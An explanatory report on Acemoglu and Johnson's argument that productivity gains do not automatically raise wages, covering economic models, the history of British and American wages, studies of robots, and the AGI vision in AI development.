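# Daron Acemoglu on the productivity bandwagon and machine usefulness

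## What the productivity bandwagon assumes and why it can fail

In *Power and Progress* (2023), the MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that new technology does not by itself make most people richer, because wages do not rise automatically with productivity. If that is right, it matters which technologies people develop, since some raise the demand for workers and others cut it. It also matters who chooses them and for what purpose. In AI, they say, too many developers aim at machines that match or surpass people and too few at tools that make people more capable. In a lecture given before the book was published, Acemoglu and Johnson (2022) argued that people who believe every advance ends up helping workers can welcome nearly all of them, but that the choice of direction matters more once that belief is abandoned.

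Acemoglu and Johnson use "productivity bandwagon" for the belief that better technology brings higher wages, more opportunity and better health, and that everybody gains eventually. Johnson described it this way to an interviewer, Viswanath, in *Why the Power of Technology Rarely Goes to the People*, and disputed the "eventually". *What is a productivity bandwagon?*, a glossary entry from MIT Sloan, at their own university, gives the term the opposite meaning. It defines the bandwagon as the good outcome, in which innovation helps workers and prosperity spreads, and urges society to aim for it. This report always uses the term for the mistaken assumption.

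### From better machines to higher wages

The reasoning behind the bandwagon is plausible. When a firm adopts a better machine, its workers produce more per hour, its costs fall, and it can profit by expanding. To expand, it needs more workers, and so do other firms in the same position. Competition for those workers pushes wages up.

The productivity bandwagon depends on two conditions. New machines must leave useful work for additional workers to do, or firms will expand without hiring. Workers must also be able to leave for a better offer, or employers won't have to raise wages to compete for them.

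Adam Smith set out the competitive part of the argument in *An Inquiry into the Nature and Causes of the Wealth of Nations* (1776). When the demand for labor grows every year, he wrote, masters "bid against one another, in order to get workmen". He attributed high wages to the growth of wealth rather than its level. England was richer than North America, but North America was growing faster, and a common laborer in New York earned the equivalent of 24 pence a day, compared with about 18 in London.

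In their lecture, Acemoglu and Johnson base their claim about Smith on a different sentence, about "better machinery", which supports them less well than they suggest. It comes from a passage on why manufactured goods get cheaper. Smith attributes higher wages there to "the flourishing circumstances of the society", and mentions them only to say that the fall in the labor required will outweigh them. His chapter on wages is a better source, and it also contains a good part of the case against the bandwagon. Smith thought employers had a constant tacit agreement not to raise pay, which only a scarcity of workers would break. Employers could also hold out longer in a dispute, and the law at the time prohibited workers, but not employers, from banding together.

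### Ricardo changes his mind

David Ricardo, the other founding figure in the story, held the optimistic view for most of his short career in economics. In 1819 he still denied in Parliament that machines reduced the demand for workers. Two years later he added a chapter, "On Machinery", to the third edition of *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, arguing that replacing human labor with machines is often "very injurious to the interests of the class of labourers".

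In the chapter's numerical example, a capitalist has £20,000, with £7,000 in buildings and equipment and £13,000 spent on wages each year. The workers produce goods worth £15,000 a year, which leaves a profit of £2,000. One year the capitalist has half the workers build a machine, worth £7,500 when finished, while the other half produce goods worth £7,500. The capitalist is no poorer and still takes £2,000 in profit, but only £5,500 remains for the next year's wages, less than half the previous £13,000.

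In Ricardo's example total output falls, at least for a time, whereas Acemoglu and Johnson are concerned with technology that raises output without raising pay. A case later in Ricardo's chapter is closer to theirs. A farmer who finds that food for fifty men would do more good as feed for horses will replace the men with horses. Total produce can then rise while the demand for labor falls. The economist Nassau Senior, replying in *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages* (1830), argued that machinery could lower wages in general in only two cases: when building it draws labor away from making the goods that workers live on, and when the machine itself consumes such goods, as a horse does, faster than it produces them.

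Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning From Ricardo and Thompson*, suggest that Ricardo changed his mind because of the handloom weavers, whose wages collapsed as power looms spread and whose anger was hard to miss in Parliament when he took a seat there in 1819. They note that he had rejected a similar theoretical argument from the writer John Barton in 1817, which makes events the likelier cause. That inference is reasonable but unproven, and in the chapter itself Ricardo gives a purely theoretical explanation, that he had mistakenly supposed total produce must grow whenever owners' net income grows.

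Ricardo did not turn against machines. He ends the chapter by warning that a country that discourages them will drive its capital abroad, where it won't employ the country's own workers. He adds that inventions arrive gradually, and that the savings they make possible should in time restore the demand for labor.

### Why the standard model implies the bandwagon

Modern economists have a more exact reason for optimism than Smith had. A common way to describe a whole economy is the Cobb-Douglas production function:

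Y = A K^a L^(1−a)

Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, software), L is the number of workers, A is the level of technology, and a is a fixed number between 0 and 1. A competitive firm keeps hiring until one more worker adds only as much as that worker costs. The wage therefore equals marginal productivity, the rate at which output rises as L rises:

w = (1−a) A K^a L^(−a) = (1−a) Y/L

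Y/L is average productivity, or output per worker, and 1−a is labor's share of income. Because a is constant, the wage is a fixed fraction of output per worker, and a 10% improvement in technology raises both by 10%. The bandwagon therefore follows from the form of the function, without any evidence about actual machines.

The result also holds in more general models, and *Robot Arithmetic* (Caselli and Manning 2017) gives what is probably its strongest formal defense. The paper assumes constant returns to scale (doubling every input doubles output), perfect competition, and a constant interest rate. Payments to labor and capital then add up to total output, so total wages are what remains after firms pay for capital. A better technology yields more output from the same inputs. If capital costs the same as before, all the extra output goes to wages, and any new machines that firms buy only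 cover their own cost. The argument applies whether the technology is a better shovel or a robot. With many kinds of workers and goods, Caselli and Manning show that the average real wage still rises as long as investment goods do not become more expensive relative to consumer goods, and most data suggest they have not.

Acemoglu and Johnson agree that average and marginal productivity move together under Cobb-Douglas, and also under constant returns when the cost of capital is fixed. The disagreement is over whether those assumptions describe the world and how long the result takes to hold. If automation makes everyone want machines at once, the return on capital may rise, and its owners then take some or all of the gain. Caselli and Manning derive this result when they relax their assumption about the interest rate. They find that wages can also fall if technology lets firms raise their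 markups, or if a scarce input other than labor captures the benefit. Their analysis compares long-run states of the economy and leaves out the transition between them. They also point out that the average wage can rise while most workers lose. Acemoglu's own objection concerns technology. In an article on capital and wages, Acemoglu (2024) grants that more capital always raises wages in the competitive model, but only if it leaves firms' techniques unchanged.

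### When automation separates average from marginal productivity

If the owner of a warehouse with fifty pickers installs machines to do the picking and keeps five people to supervise them, output per worker multiplies. But a sixth supervisor would add almost nothing, so the owner has no reason to compete with other employers to hire one. What an employer will pay depends on marginal productivity, the output one more worker would add, rather than the average productivity reported in national statistics.

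Acemoglu and the economist Pascual Restrepo built a model around this difference. In the model, production requires a range of tasks. Machines can do the tasks up to a certain boundary, and people do the rest. Automation moves the boundary, so machines take over tasks that people used to do. New tasks that require human skill extend the range at the other end. In the simplest version of the model, labor's share of income equals the fraction of tasks that people perform. The Cobb-Douglas formula treats progress as a rise in A and holds the exponent a constant, so it leaves out the effect of automation, which raises a.

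The effect on pay follows from an identity:

wage = labor share × output per worker

Automation affects wages in two opposing ways. It lowers costs, which raises output and the demand for labor (the productivity effect). It also shifts tasks from people to machines, which reduces labor's share of output (the displacement effect). Wages rise if the productivity effect is larger and fall if it is smaller.

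The size of the productivity effect depends on how much cheaper the machine is than the worker it replaces. A much cheaper machine raises output substantially, but a firm will also install one that is only slightly cheaper. The worker then still loses the task, and the economy gains almost nothing to offset the loss. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this so-so automation. An example would be a self-checkout till that costs the shop a little less than a cashier. Workers therefore have more to fear from machines that save little money than from machines that save a lot, at least for a given number of tasks lost.

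In a hypothetical example, output per worker is 100 and the labor share is 0.60, so the wage is 60. Automation then cuts the labor share to 0.50.

| Illustration | Output per worker | Labor share | Wage | Left for owners of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 100 | 0.60 | 60 | 40 |
| Automation, output up 10% | 110 | 0.50 | 55 | 55 |
| Automation, output up 20% | 120 | 0.50 | 60 | 60 |
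| Automation, output up 30% | 130 | 0.50 | 65 | 65 |
| Automation with new tasks, output up 10% | 110 | 0.60 | 66 | 44 |

Output has to rise by 20% just to keep the wage unchanged. If it rises by only 10%, workers are poorer even though the economy is more productive. If it rises by 30%, workers gain 5 and the owners of capital gain 25, so a large share of income shifts to capital even though pay rises. The last row matters most for the rest of the argument. When new tasks restore labor's share to 0.60, workers do better from a 10% rise in output than they did from a 30% rise without those tasks.

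New tasks are the more powerful remedy in the theory as well. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, conclude that new tasks always raise both the labor share and the demand for labor. Automation can also create demand for labor less directly. A firm whose costs have fallen may sell enough more to hire workers for the tasks it has not automated, depending on how strongly customers respond to a lower price. Another industry may expand because its inputs have become cheap, as handloom weaving did when machines first spun cotton. Acemoglu and Johnson accept that both effects can occur and claim only that neither is guaranteed.

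Economists cannot tell from theory alone whether the productivity effect outweighs the displacement effect. In the baseline version of *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), AI capital and human labor complement each other enough that automation raises wages while still shifting income toward capital. If the two are perfect substitutes, the wage falls. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models machines that improve as firms collect data. In that model, the productivity and displacement effects eventually cancel exactly and wages stagnate if the tasks in production are hard to substitute for one another, but if substitution is easy, automation remains incomplete and wages keep growing. The outcome therefore depends largely on quantities that economists have to estimate, and the evidence on AI is still at an early stage.

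### When employers keep the gain

In an unfriendly review of the book, the policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz (2024) complained that Acemoglu and Johnson's argument hinges on replacing productivity, the variable other economists use, with marginal productivity. This is a fair account of their argument about automation, but it misses their argument about power, which is that workers can gain nothing from a rise in marginal productivity, however large.

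The bandwagon depends on employers competing for workers and workers being free to leave. Serfs and enslaved people could not leave for a better offer. In his *Power and Progress* lecture, summarized by Markus' Academy, Acemoglu used the medieval windmill and the cotton gin as examples. Both raised productivity enormously, but coercion kept workers from benefiting. Acemoglu and Johnson note that in models where employers can spend resources on forcing people to work, higher productivity can even go together with lower wages.

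Free workers can lose out in a milder way. Many jobs generate a rent, a surplus above what the worker could earn elsewhere or above the firm's normal profit, which the worker and the firm split. When workers have little bargaining power, most of the gain from a new technology goes to the firm. The technology can also change the split. Monitoring tools may move rents from workers to firms, because an employer who can watch every movement on the shop floor no longer needs to pay extra for effort or goodwill.

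This makes the labor share harder to interpret. If, in the earlier illustration, new tasks raise the value of an additional worker to 66 but employers hold pay at 60, the labor share drops to about 0.55, with output per worker at 110. The statistics then look much as they would after automation, even though machines have not displaced workers on balance. The simple task model excludes such cases because it assumes competitive markets. A falling labor share is consistent with automation, with employers holding down pay, or with both, and telling them apart requires other evidence.

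### What the authors require for shared gains

Acemoglu and Johnson set two conditions for the productivity bandwagon to work. New technology has to raise workers' marginal productivity, above all by creating new tasks as well as automating old ones. Workers also need enough power, through unions, the vote, or norms about fair pay, to get a share of what they add. They regard these conditions as separate, since even technology that meets the first may not raise wages where a narrow elite holds power and workers cannot bargain collectively.

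In Acemoglu's framework, automation always reduces labor's share of income, but it need not make workers poorer, although critics sometimes read the argument as saying that it does. Wages can still rise if productivity grows fast enough and workers get some of the growth. By this account, rapid automation and rising pay went together in the decades after the Second World War. Acemoglu also told the policy analyst Kathryn Zickuhr, in *In Conversation with Daron Acemoglu*, that people today are far more prosperous and healthier than those of 300 years ago, and that this would have been impossible without the technology of the past 250 years. He disagrees with techno-optimists about whether those gains were bound to reach ordinary workers or whether workers first had to win them.

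## What happened to wages after past waves of technology

Most of Acemoglu and Johnson's evidence against the bandwagon comes from history. They said in a lecture that medieval and early modern peasants gained almost nothing from better plows, smarter crop rotation, more horses and improved mills. Coercion explains this, as it does with the windmill. The British Industrial Revolution is a better test of the argument about machines because workers could, at least in principle, change employers.

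### The handloom weavers

Inventors mechanized the spinning of cotton into yarn before they mechanized the weaving of yarn into cloth. In the early 1700s, spinning 100 pounds of cotton by hand took over 50,000 hours. Machines cut this to 2,000 hours after 1780 and to 300 by about 1795. Yarn became cheap, and because weavers still worked by hand, usually at home, demand for them soared. Many former spinners became weavers. Acemoglu and Johnson describe the years from 1780 to 1800 as a golden age, when by some accounts weavers earned 40 shillings for a four-day week. Automating spinning had raised weavers' pay, as believers in the bandwagon would expect.

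Factory owners then brought in the power loom. Handloom weavers' average weekly earnings fell from 240 pence in 1806 to 99 in 1820 and 75 in 1830. A parliamentary committee estimated in 1835 that a weaver's weekly income bought an average of 281 pounds of basic foods around 1800, but only 103 pounds between 1818 and 1825.

Few weavers could move into the factories. In 1820 cotton factories employed about 11,000 people in weaving, while 240,000 still worked at handlooms. Factory workers did not share much of the gain either. Their weekly pay rose from 121 pence in 1806 to 124 in 1820, but after inflation it fell by about 10%. The historian David Landes thought the weavers kept to their handlooms partly because they refused to trade independence for factory discipline. Acemoglu and Johnson put more weight on the lack of other work.

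Power looms can't explain the whole collapse. Most of the fall in weavers' cash earnings had happened by 1820, when Britain had only about 14,000 power looms, and the earliest of these worked hardly faster than a handloom. Handloom weaving was easy to learn, and the number of handloom weavers grew from 184,000 in 1806 to 240,000 in 1820. Overcrowding probably caused much of the early fall in earnings, and the spread of power looms in the 1820s then prevented a recovery. Even so, the weavers are a clear case of workers in a fast-growing, highly productive industry becoming much poorer.

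### When British wages rose

The weavers were one trade, and historians have argued for decades over what happened to British workers as a whole. Any estimate of real wages combines a series of money wages with an index of prices. Charles Feinstein built his mostly from wage records that earlier statisticians had compiled. Robert Allen kept Feinstein's wages and revised the prices. Gregory Clark constructed his own series for both and reached a more optimistic result. More recently Morgan Kelly, Joel Mokyr and Cormac Ó Gráda used farm wages, adjusted for changes in each county's population. Acemoglu and Johnson compare several of the results:

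| Estimate | Rise in real wages, 1770 to 1833 | Approximate rise per year |
|---|---|---|
| Clark | 40% | 0.5% |
| Feinstein | 21% | 0.3% |
| Kelly and colleagues, using Clark's prices | 13% | 0.2% |
| Kelly and colleagues, using Allen's prices | 8% | 0.1% |

The choice of wages matters at least as much as the choice of prices, since Clark's prices give 40% with one set of wages and 13% with another. The historians disagree less about timing. Real wages hardly rise until well into the 1810s in Clark's series, and until the middle or late 1820s in Feinstein's and Allen's. Historians widely agree that real wages grew steadily from the middle or late 1830s. Acemoglu and Johnson prefer Allen's index, but the weavers' collapse also appears with Clark's.

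Slow wage growth counts against the bandwagon only if productivity was growing faster. In Noahpinion's *Book review*, the economics blogger Noah Smith cites estimates by the economic historian Nicholas Crafts that British real wages rose about 12% between 1770 and 1820, while output per worker rose about 16%. Profits rose from 17% of national income in 1770 to 31% in 1860, but largely at the expense of landowners' rents, and labor's share barely changed. If Crafts is right, the average worker gained little because productivity grew slowly.

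This is a serious problem for anyone who cites the period as proof that pay and productivity diverged across a whole economy. It is less of a problem for the argument about cotton. The industry made up only 7 or 8% of the British economy in the early 1810s, so its productivity could rise very fast without moving the national average much. Real pay across the industry, including both factory workers and handloom weavers, fell by about half between 1806 and 1820.

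Acemoglu and Johnson date widely shared prosperity from about 1850 and attribute it to new tasks and a shift in power. Railways needed conductors, mechanics and engineers, and paid them well, partly because managers could not watch railway staff as closely as factory hands. Manufacturers began to hire for design, maintenance and clerical work. American firms, short of skilled labor, had developed machinery and standard parts that made less skilled workers more productive, and their methods spread to Britain. Fewer than one man in ten could vote before 1832, but Parliament later widened the franchise and, in 1871, formally recognized trade unions.

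The dates fit this explanation only loosely. Wages began to rise steadily in the 1830s, when the railway age had barely started and decades before unions were recognized. Unions and the vote therefore cannot explain why wages started to rise, though they may help to explain why the gains lasted and why working conditions eventually improved.

### American wages before and after 1980

Labor's share of income rose in the United States during the first eight decades of the twentieth century, and it is higher today in rich, heavily automated countries than in poor ones. Automation alone would have lowered it ever since the first spinning machines. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, attribute the difference mainly to new kinds of work. They cite an estimate that more than six in ten American workers in 2018 had occupational specialties that did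 not exist in 1940. A new specialty need not be a good job, however. Amazon created over 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, but most are in warehousing and delivery, which require little scarce expertise and therefore pay low wages.

Firms automated rapidly in the three decades after the Second World War, yet wages grew quickly along with productivity, and the pay of less skilled workers sometimes grew faster than pay at the top. Acemoglu said in a 2024 interview, Social Science Bites' *Daron Acemoglu on Artificial Intelligence*, that the "secret sauce" was that employers also introduced technologies that increased what workers contributed. Much of the new work was in skilled factory and office jobs open to people without a degree, such as operating numerically controlled machine tools. Unions were also strong enough to bargain over how firms introduced machines. The United Auto Workers,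 for example, fought General Motors to secure training and new tasks for the operators of automated machinery.

Around 1980 both supports for wages weakened. Businesses organized against unions and regulation, and firms used computers largely to automate. Acemoglu and Johnson present estimates in which new tasks roughly offset automation between 1947 and 1987, but from 1987 to 2017 automation sped up and new tasks appeared more slowly. Economists infer these estimates from changes in labor's share of each industry's income rather than by counting machines and tasks, so the estimates are partly an interpretation of the decline in labor's share that they help to explain. After 1980 much of the new work also shifted to professional, technical and managerial jobs, which were out of reach for most of the factory and clerical workers whom machines displaced.

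Between 1981 and 2016, labor's share of value added in US manufacturing fell from 74% to 46%, according to Acemoglu and colleagues. Labor's share of national income fell much less, from 58% to 52%. For a given output per worker, average pay was about 10% lower nationally, and 38% lower in manufacturing, than it would have been if labor's share had not changed.

The national figure supports part of Noah Smith's argument on Noahpinion that average pay largely kept up with productivity after the 1970s, and that hourly compensation kept rising, though slowly, once benefits are included. On this view, slow productivity growth is the main reason for slow wage growth. But slower productivity growth should have meant smaller raises for everyone, so it does not explain why less educated workers took real pay cuts while graduates pulled ahead.

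### What the studies of automation can identify

To find out whether machines caused any of this, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, compared 722 commuting zones (local labor markets) between 1990 and 2007. They calculated each area's exposure to robots from the industries it had before robots spread and from how quickly European firms in those industries adopted them. They did not rely on each area's own robot purchases, because a local slump could affect both those purchases and wages. An area with many car plants therefore counts as exposed even if those plants bought few robots.

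One more robot per thousand workers lowered an area's share of people in work by 0.39 percentage points and its wages by 0.77%, relative to an area with no exposure to robots. That is about six jobs per robot, including jobs lost in local shops and services because factory workers had less to spend. The more exposed areas had not followed a different trend between 1970 and 1990, and the result holds when the car industry is excluded. The main remaining risk is that the estimates pick up something else that hit the same industries in both Europe and America. Acemoglu and Restrepo adjust for several candidates, including imports from China, which they estimate affected employment two and a half times as much as robots did.

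The local estimates do not give the national effect, since robots in Detroit make cars cheaper for buyers everywhere. To allow for this, Acemoglu and Restrepo added a model of trade between areas, which reduces the losses to 0.2 percentage points of employment and 0.42% of wages. These national figures deserve less confidence than the local ones because they depend on the model's assumptions, such as that robots cut costs by about 30%.

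The same study found no negative effect from other information technology. Acemoglu and Restrepo say this supports their theory, in which automation harms workers in a way that other investment does not. Noah Smith sees a contradiction with the book, which calls digital technologies "the graveyard of shared prosperity". Both readings have some merit, because the result fits the theory but also means that evidence about robots does not show how computers in general affect workers.

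In their 2022 study, *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality*, Acemoglu and Restrepo divided American workers into demographic groups and measured how much each group specialized in tasks that machines could take over, in industries that were automating quickly. Wages fell furthest behind in the most exposed groups. Acemoglu and Johnson summarize the result as showing that automation caused 50 to 70% of the changes in the US wage structure between 1980 and 2016.

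"Wage structure" here means differences in pay between groups, so the figure leaves out inequality within groups. It also does not show whether automation raised or lowered the average wage, because comparing groups misses any gain or loss they share. The estimate could be too high if another change, such as weaker unions, hit the same workers in the same industries and the study's adjustments did not fully remove its effect.

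Noahpinion lists other studies, from Canada, Spain and Japan, in which firms that adopted robots hired more people. These findings need not conflict with the American results. A firm that lowers its costs with robots can take customers from its rivals, and a study of adopters alone misses the jobs those rivals then cut. This does not explain another result on the list, however. Mann and Püttmann looked at whole local labor markets in the US and found that advances in automation, measured by patents, tended to raise employment. Economists therefore still disagree about the effect of robots, and even more about the effect of automation in general.

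### Does the record show that innovation needs steering?

Noah Smith objects more broadly that none of this history supports the book's main recommendation, to steer innovation away from automation and toward tools that create work for people. He suspects that Acemoglu and Johnson classify technologies by their results, emphasizing new jobs when wages rose and automation when wages stagnated. Wages rose in the age of the telegraph, for example, and he says they emphasize the new jobs for operators and pass over the messengers who lost theirs. He also points out that Chinese and Bangladeshi workers used descendants of the same textile machines while their incomes soared. He finds no example in the book of a government or union that pushed a firm to develop a different technology to benefit workers. In his view, the auto workers' union won training for a technology that firms had already chosen.

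The example of China and Bangladesh is compatible with the theory, under which the same machine can raise wages in one economy and lower them in another, depending on what other work is available. But it suggests that the power loom was not an inherently bad technology, and that British weavers may have needed better alternative work more than different machines.

The best evidence that people can influence the choice of technology comes from research on robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo note that European firms adopted robots faster than American ones largely because Europe's population was aging faster. Firms automate more when workers become scarce, so the extent of automation depends on incentives as well as engineering. Colt's armory in nineteenth-century America is another example. By one superintendent's account, its interchangeable parts cut labor requirements by about half, but the work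 called for "first-class labour" at the highest pay.

This evidence shows that firms have some choice of technology, which Noah Smith doubts. He also doubts that officials could predict which inventions will help workers, and the evidence doesn't show that they could. He recalls that experts once expected AI to replace radiologists within a few years, but demand for radiologists boomed.

### Refuted or only delayed?

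A defender of the bandwagon can accept almost everything above and reply that the gains did eventually come. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, whom Acemoglu and Johnson quote as a modern believer, said, "Could we have a bad twenty years? Absolutely." The weavers' bad years lasted much longer, since someone who was 20 in 1806 would have been 64 in 1850, when Acemoglu and Johnson think prosperity began to spread.

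There is also disagreement over why British wages eventually rose. If railways and new kinds of factory work raised them, the gains came from different technologies rather than as a delayed effect of the power loom, and people might have developed those technologies sooner, later or not at all. Acemoglu makes the same argument about American farming, which employed about half the labor force in the later nineteenth century and now employs about 2%. Displaced farm workers and their children found jobs because manufacturing was booming and high schools were spreading. He told Social Science Bites that this happened "not out of benevolent planning". When Edmonds suggested that the market had eventually sorted the problem out, Acemoglu agreed but would not count on that happening again.

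The record therefore refutes the belief that gains from technology come automatically and reach everyone within a working life. Caselli and Manning defend a weaker claim on theoretical grounds, that better technology raises the average wage in the long run. The record does not refute this, and could not easily do so, because the claim does not specify when wages must rise.

### Jobs exposed to AI

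Early studies of AI found little effect on pay or employment. In 2022, Acemoglu, Autor and two colleagues studied online job advertisements and found no discernible relationship between an occupation's exposure to AI and its growth in employment or wages. Nine months after the book appeared, Noah Smith added that US wages had risen and inequality had stayed flat during the years in which AI took off. Both observations mostly concern the period before generative AI was widely used, so they are weak evidence about the systems of 2026.

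Translators offer an early sign of displacement. Acemoglu and colleagues report that their employment in the US has fallen modestly as AI translation has improved, and that forecasters expect it to fall further. According to Fortune (2026), Acemoglu regards the economist Erik Brynjolfsson as "the main scholar showing the potential job losses from AI". Brynjolfsson's evidence includes Canaries, a dashboard built on records from the payroll company ADP, which can quickly show whether employers are cutting back in occupations exposed to AI. As with robots, though, a decline relative to other occupations would not show how many jobs the economy had lost overall, or whether new work was appearing elsewhere. In *Automation Led to Economic Misery. AI Doesn’t Have To*, Acemoglu (2026) blames digital technology for forty years of rising inequality but argues that AI could still take a different course.

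## How the beliefs of powerful people steer technology

Acemoglu's view that AI could still take a different course assumes that people can choose its direction. *Power and Progress* argues that they can, but that a small group usually makes the choice. The same body of knowledge can support several kinds of product, and nobody knows in advance which will work best. Inventors and executives therefore rely on a vision, a shared belief about what the technology is for. If they have past successes and access to people with money, others adopt the belief. Investors fund products based on it, talented engineers follow the funding, and competing designs never get the resources needed to show whether they work.

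There was more than one vision for computers in the early days of computing. Many hackers disliked authority, and IBM in particular, and wanted computers to give workers more autonomy. One of them mocked the industry's approach as "Designed by Geniuses for Use by Idiots". Acemoglu and Johnson argue that a different vision then won, in which companies used software to reorganize themselves and rely less on low-skilled workers. German and Japanese manufacturers also automated quickly, but they created new technical tasks and retrained people to do them. Beliefs may not fully explain that difference, since labor laws and unions also differed between these countries.

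### De Lesseps at Suez and Panama

The book's main historical example is Ferdinand de Lesseps, a retired French diplomat with no engineering training. In 1854 he used an old friendship with Egypt's new ruler, Muhammad Said, to get permission for a canal from the Mediterranean to the Red Sea. He wanted it at sea level, without locks. French investors bought just over half the shares and Said took most of the rest. Egypt supplied tens of thousands of forced laborers, and after it withdrew them in the 1860s, contractors finished the work with steam dredgers. The canal opened in 1869 and eventually made its shareholders a lot of money.

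Ten years later de Lesseps convened a congress in Paris to settle the design of a canal through Panama. The French engineer Adolphe Godin de Lépinay proposed damming the rivers to make a lake well above sea level and lifting ships up to it through locks. De Lesseps insisted on another sea-level canal, and the congress voted for it. His first share offer failed, but he toured Panama and the United States to promote the project. In 1880 more than 100,000 people subscribed for shares.

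Panama had hills, violent floods, yellow fever and malaria, none of which had been much of an obstacle at Suez. By the usual estimate, about 20,000 workers died. The company collapsed in 1889, and hundreds of thousands of small investors lost their savings. The canal the United States opened in 1914 has locks and an artificial lake, much as Godin de Lépinay had proposed.

Comparing Suez with Panama is useful because de Lesseps and his vision stayed the same while the conditions changed. His success at Suez gave him the standing to raise money for Panama, but he had learned nothing there about tropical rivers. But one failure can't show how often a persuasive leader defeats a better design. Panama also differs from the cases that worry Acemoglu and Johnson most. The project ran out of money because the canal couldn't be built as planned, whereas a technology that works as intended and lowers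 wages can keep making money for its backers.

### Control presented as progress

In 1791 the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham published his plan for the panopticon, a circular building in which a guard at the center could watch everybody. His brother Samuel had devised it while working in Russia as a way to organize factories, though people now remember it as a prison. Jeremy recommended it for schools, factories, prisons and hospitals, and expected better behavior to benefit all of society. Acemoglu and Johnson use the plan to show how a vision can make control over people look like an improvement for everyone, including those being watched.

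Employers can now monitor workers with software. In December 2023 the French data-protection authority, CNIL, fined Amazon's French warehouse business €32 million for excessive monitoring. Its handheld scanners recorded how long workers were idle and flagged those who scanned items too quickly. AI can extend such monitoring to calls, messages and video, which supervisors used to spend time checking themselves. Acemoglu and Johnson count monitoring among the reasons workers have lost bargaining power.

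The Amazon case shows how closely an employer can monitor workers, but not what happened to their pay. Monitoring may also prevent accidents or expose a supervisor's favoritism. Acemoglu and Johnson's argument depends on who decides which of these uses to develop. Warehouse workers usually don't make that decision.

### From Turing to AGI

In *Not All Is Well with AI*, slides for a World Bank talk, Acemoglu (2026) traces today's dominant vision of AI to Alan Turing and the 1956 Dartmouth project, the summer workshop that launched AI as a field. In 1950 Turing proposed judging a machine by whether its written answers could pass for a person's. The Dartmouth organizers conjectured that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence. Both made human performance the standard. Acemoglu argues that this standard leads people to undervalue human abilities and prepares the way for automation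 and AGI. He argues that science fiction also contributes, because machines that assist people make duller stories.

A similar goal doesn't prove that one project grew out of another. Turing was asking whether machines could think, and the Dartmouth group wanted to understand intelligence. Neither was trying to reduce a company's payroll. In 1960 the computer scientist J.C.R. Licklider offered a rival vision, in which people and computers would work in close partnership, and many of today's office tools owe more to that idea.

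Better evidence comes from what AI companies say they are building. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under this definition, success means that people would no longer be needed for most of that work. Marketing often follows the same idea. Acemoglu complained that companies market AI agents as replacements for people, and called this "a losing proposition", in remarks republished by the MIT Stone Center, a research center on work that he co-directs.

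### Incentives that push the same way

Companies would automate a good deal even if their leaders had no ideological attachment to automation, because wages are a large cost and a machine that does the same work for less raises profits. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore list the incentives of firms and developers separately from what they call a "pervasive pro-automation ideology".

Some of these incentives favor automation that benefits nobody except the firm. Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that employers have a particular reason to automate jobs that pay a rent, meaning a wage above what the worker could earn elsewhere. Suppose a worker earns $30 an hour but could earn only $20 elsewhere, and a machine can do the job for $25. The firm saves $5 an hour by buying the machine, and the worker loses $10. But the economy spends $25 to free up labor worth $20, so it loses $5. This is an extreme case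 of so-so automation, and a manager could choose it simply by comparing the two costs, without any vision of where technology should go.

The business models of large technology companies add to the pressure. Some sell software to big firms, which often buy it to cut costs, and the same automation tool may suit thousands of customers. A tool that helps electricians diagnose unfamiliar faults requires detailed knowledge of their work, which Acemoglu says these companies lack. Other companies earn their money from advertising, which rewards them for collecting information about people and holding their attention.

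Newcomers might try something else, but the market is highly concentrated. According to Acemoglu's slides, seven companies account for 60% of the value of the Nasdaq stock exchange. Many start-ups plan from the beginning to sell their technology to one of these giants, which gives them reason to build what the giants already want. Universities offer less of an alternative than they once did. Using data from the research group Epoch AI, Acemoglu attributes 57% of AI research to industry alone and 12% to academia alone.

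Although these incentives explain a great deal, beliefs also influence which profits an executive expects and which projects are never considered for funding. To test whether beliefs have a separate effect, an economist needs to compare managers who face similar incentives but have learned different ideas.

### What business schools teach managers

Acemoglu, Alex He and Daniel le Maire (2022) tracked pay before and after firms in the United States and Denmark appointed a chief executive with a business degree, and compared it with pay at other firms. Five years later, average wages at the American firms were 6.7% lower than they would otherwise have been, and labor's share of sales was 1.8 percentage points lower. In Denmark, hourly wages were 2.8% lower. The new managers did not make their firms more productive in either country.

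Trouble at a firm could have both lowered pay and led the board to replace the manager. To make that explanation less likely, the study looked at appointments that followed a manager's retirement or death. It also examined what happened when foreign demand for a firm's exports rose for reasons outside the firm's control. Managers without business degrees shared the extra profit with workers, while those with business degrees did not. The managers with business degrees were no better at increasing sales, so the difference was in how they divided the money.

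Acemoglu and his coauthors also tested whether business schools simply attract people who are less inclined to share. In Denmark, role models influence which degree students choose, and the researchers used that influence to separate the effect of the education from that of who enrolls. They concluded that the practices and values managers learned were responsible. They estimate that the spread of business-educated managers explains about a fifth of both the slowdown in American wage growth and the fall in the labor share.

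This is good evidence that ideas affect pay, but less direct evidence for the claim about technology, because the managers changed how firms shared profits rather than which machines anyone invented. Applying the finding to AI laboratories relies on analogy.

### Is AGI an ideology or a forecast?

Acemoglu's case against AGI combines a claim about what companies should build with a claim about what AI will soon be able to do. His August essay for *Nature*, translated into French as *Pourquoi nous devons cesser de parler d’intelligence artificielle générale* (2026), describes many leading companies as obsessed with AGI and calls for tools that make human expertise more valuable. A month earlier, he had defended his forecasts in an essay for the first issue of *The Humanist Review of AI*, translated in Huxiu's *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化* (2026).

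The best known of those forecasts, which he made two years before the essay, is that AI will replace no more than 5% of human work within ten years. He expected AI to be capable of automating simple office and cognitive tasks by the end of the 2020s, and put these at about 20% of the work in the US economy. More complex work would take longer because it calls for judgment and social skill, and physical work would have to wait for better robots. From the spread of electricity, computers and computer vision, he then assumed that firms would automate only a quarter of the feasible tasks within the decade:

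20% × 1/4 = 5%

The gain in productivity also depends on how much each automated task saves. Acemoglu's slides put the saving from early generative AI at about 14.4%:

5% × 14.4% ≈ 0.7%

His forecast for GDP was higher, about 1.5% over the whole decade, because better technology also attracts investment.

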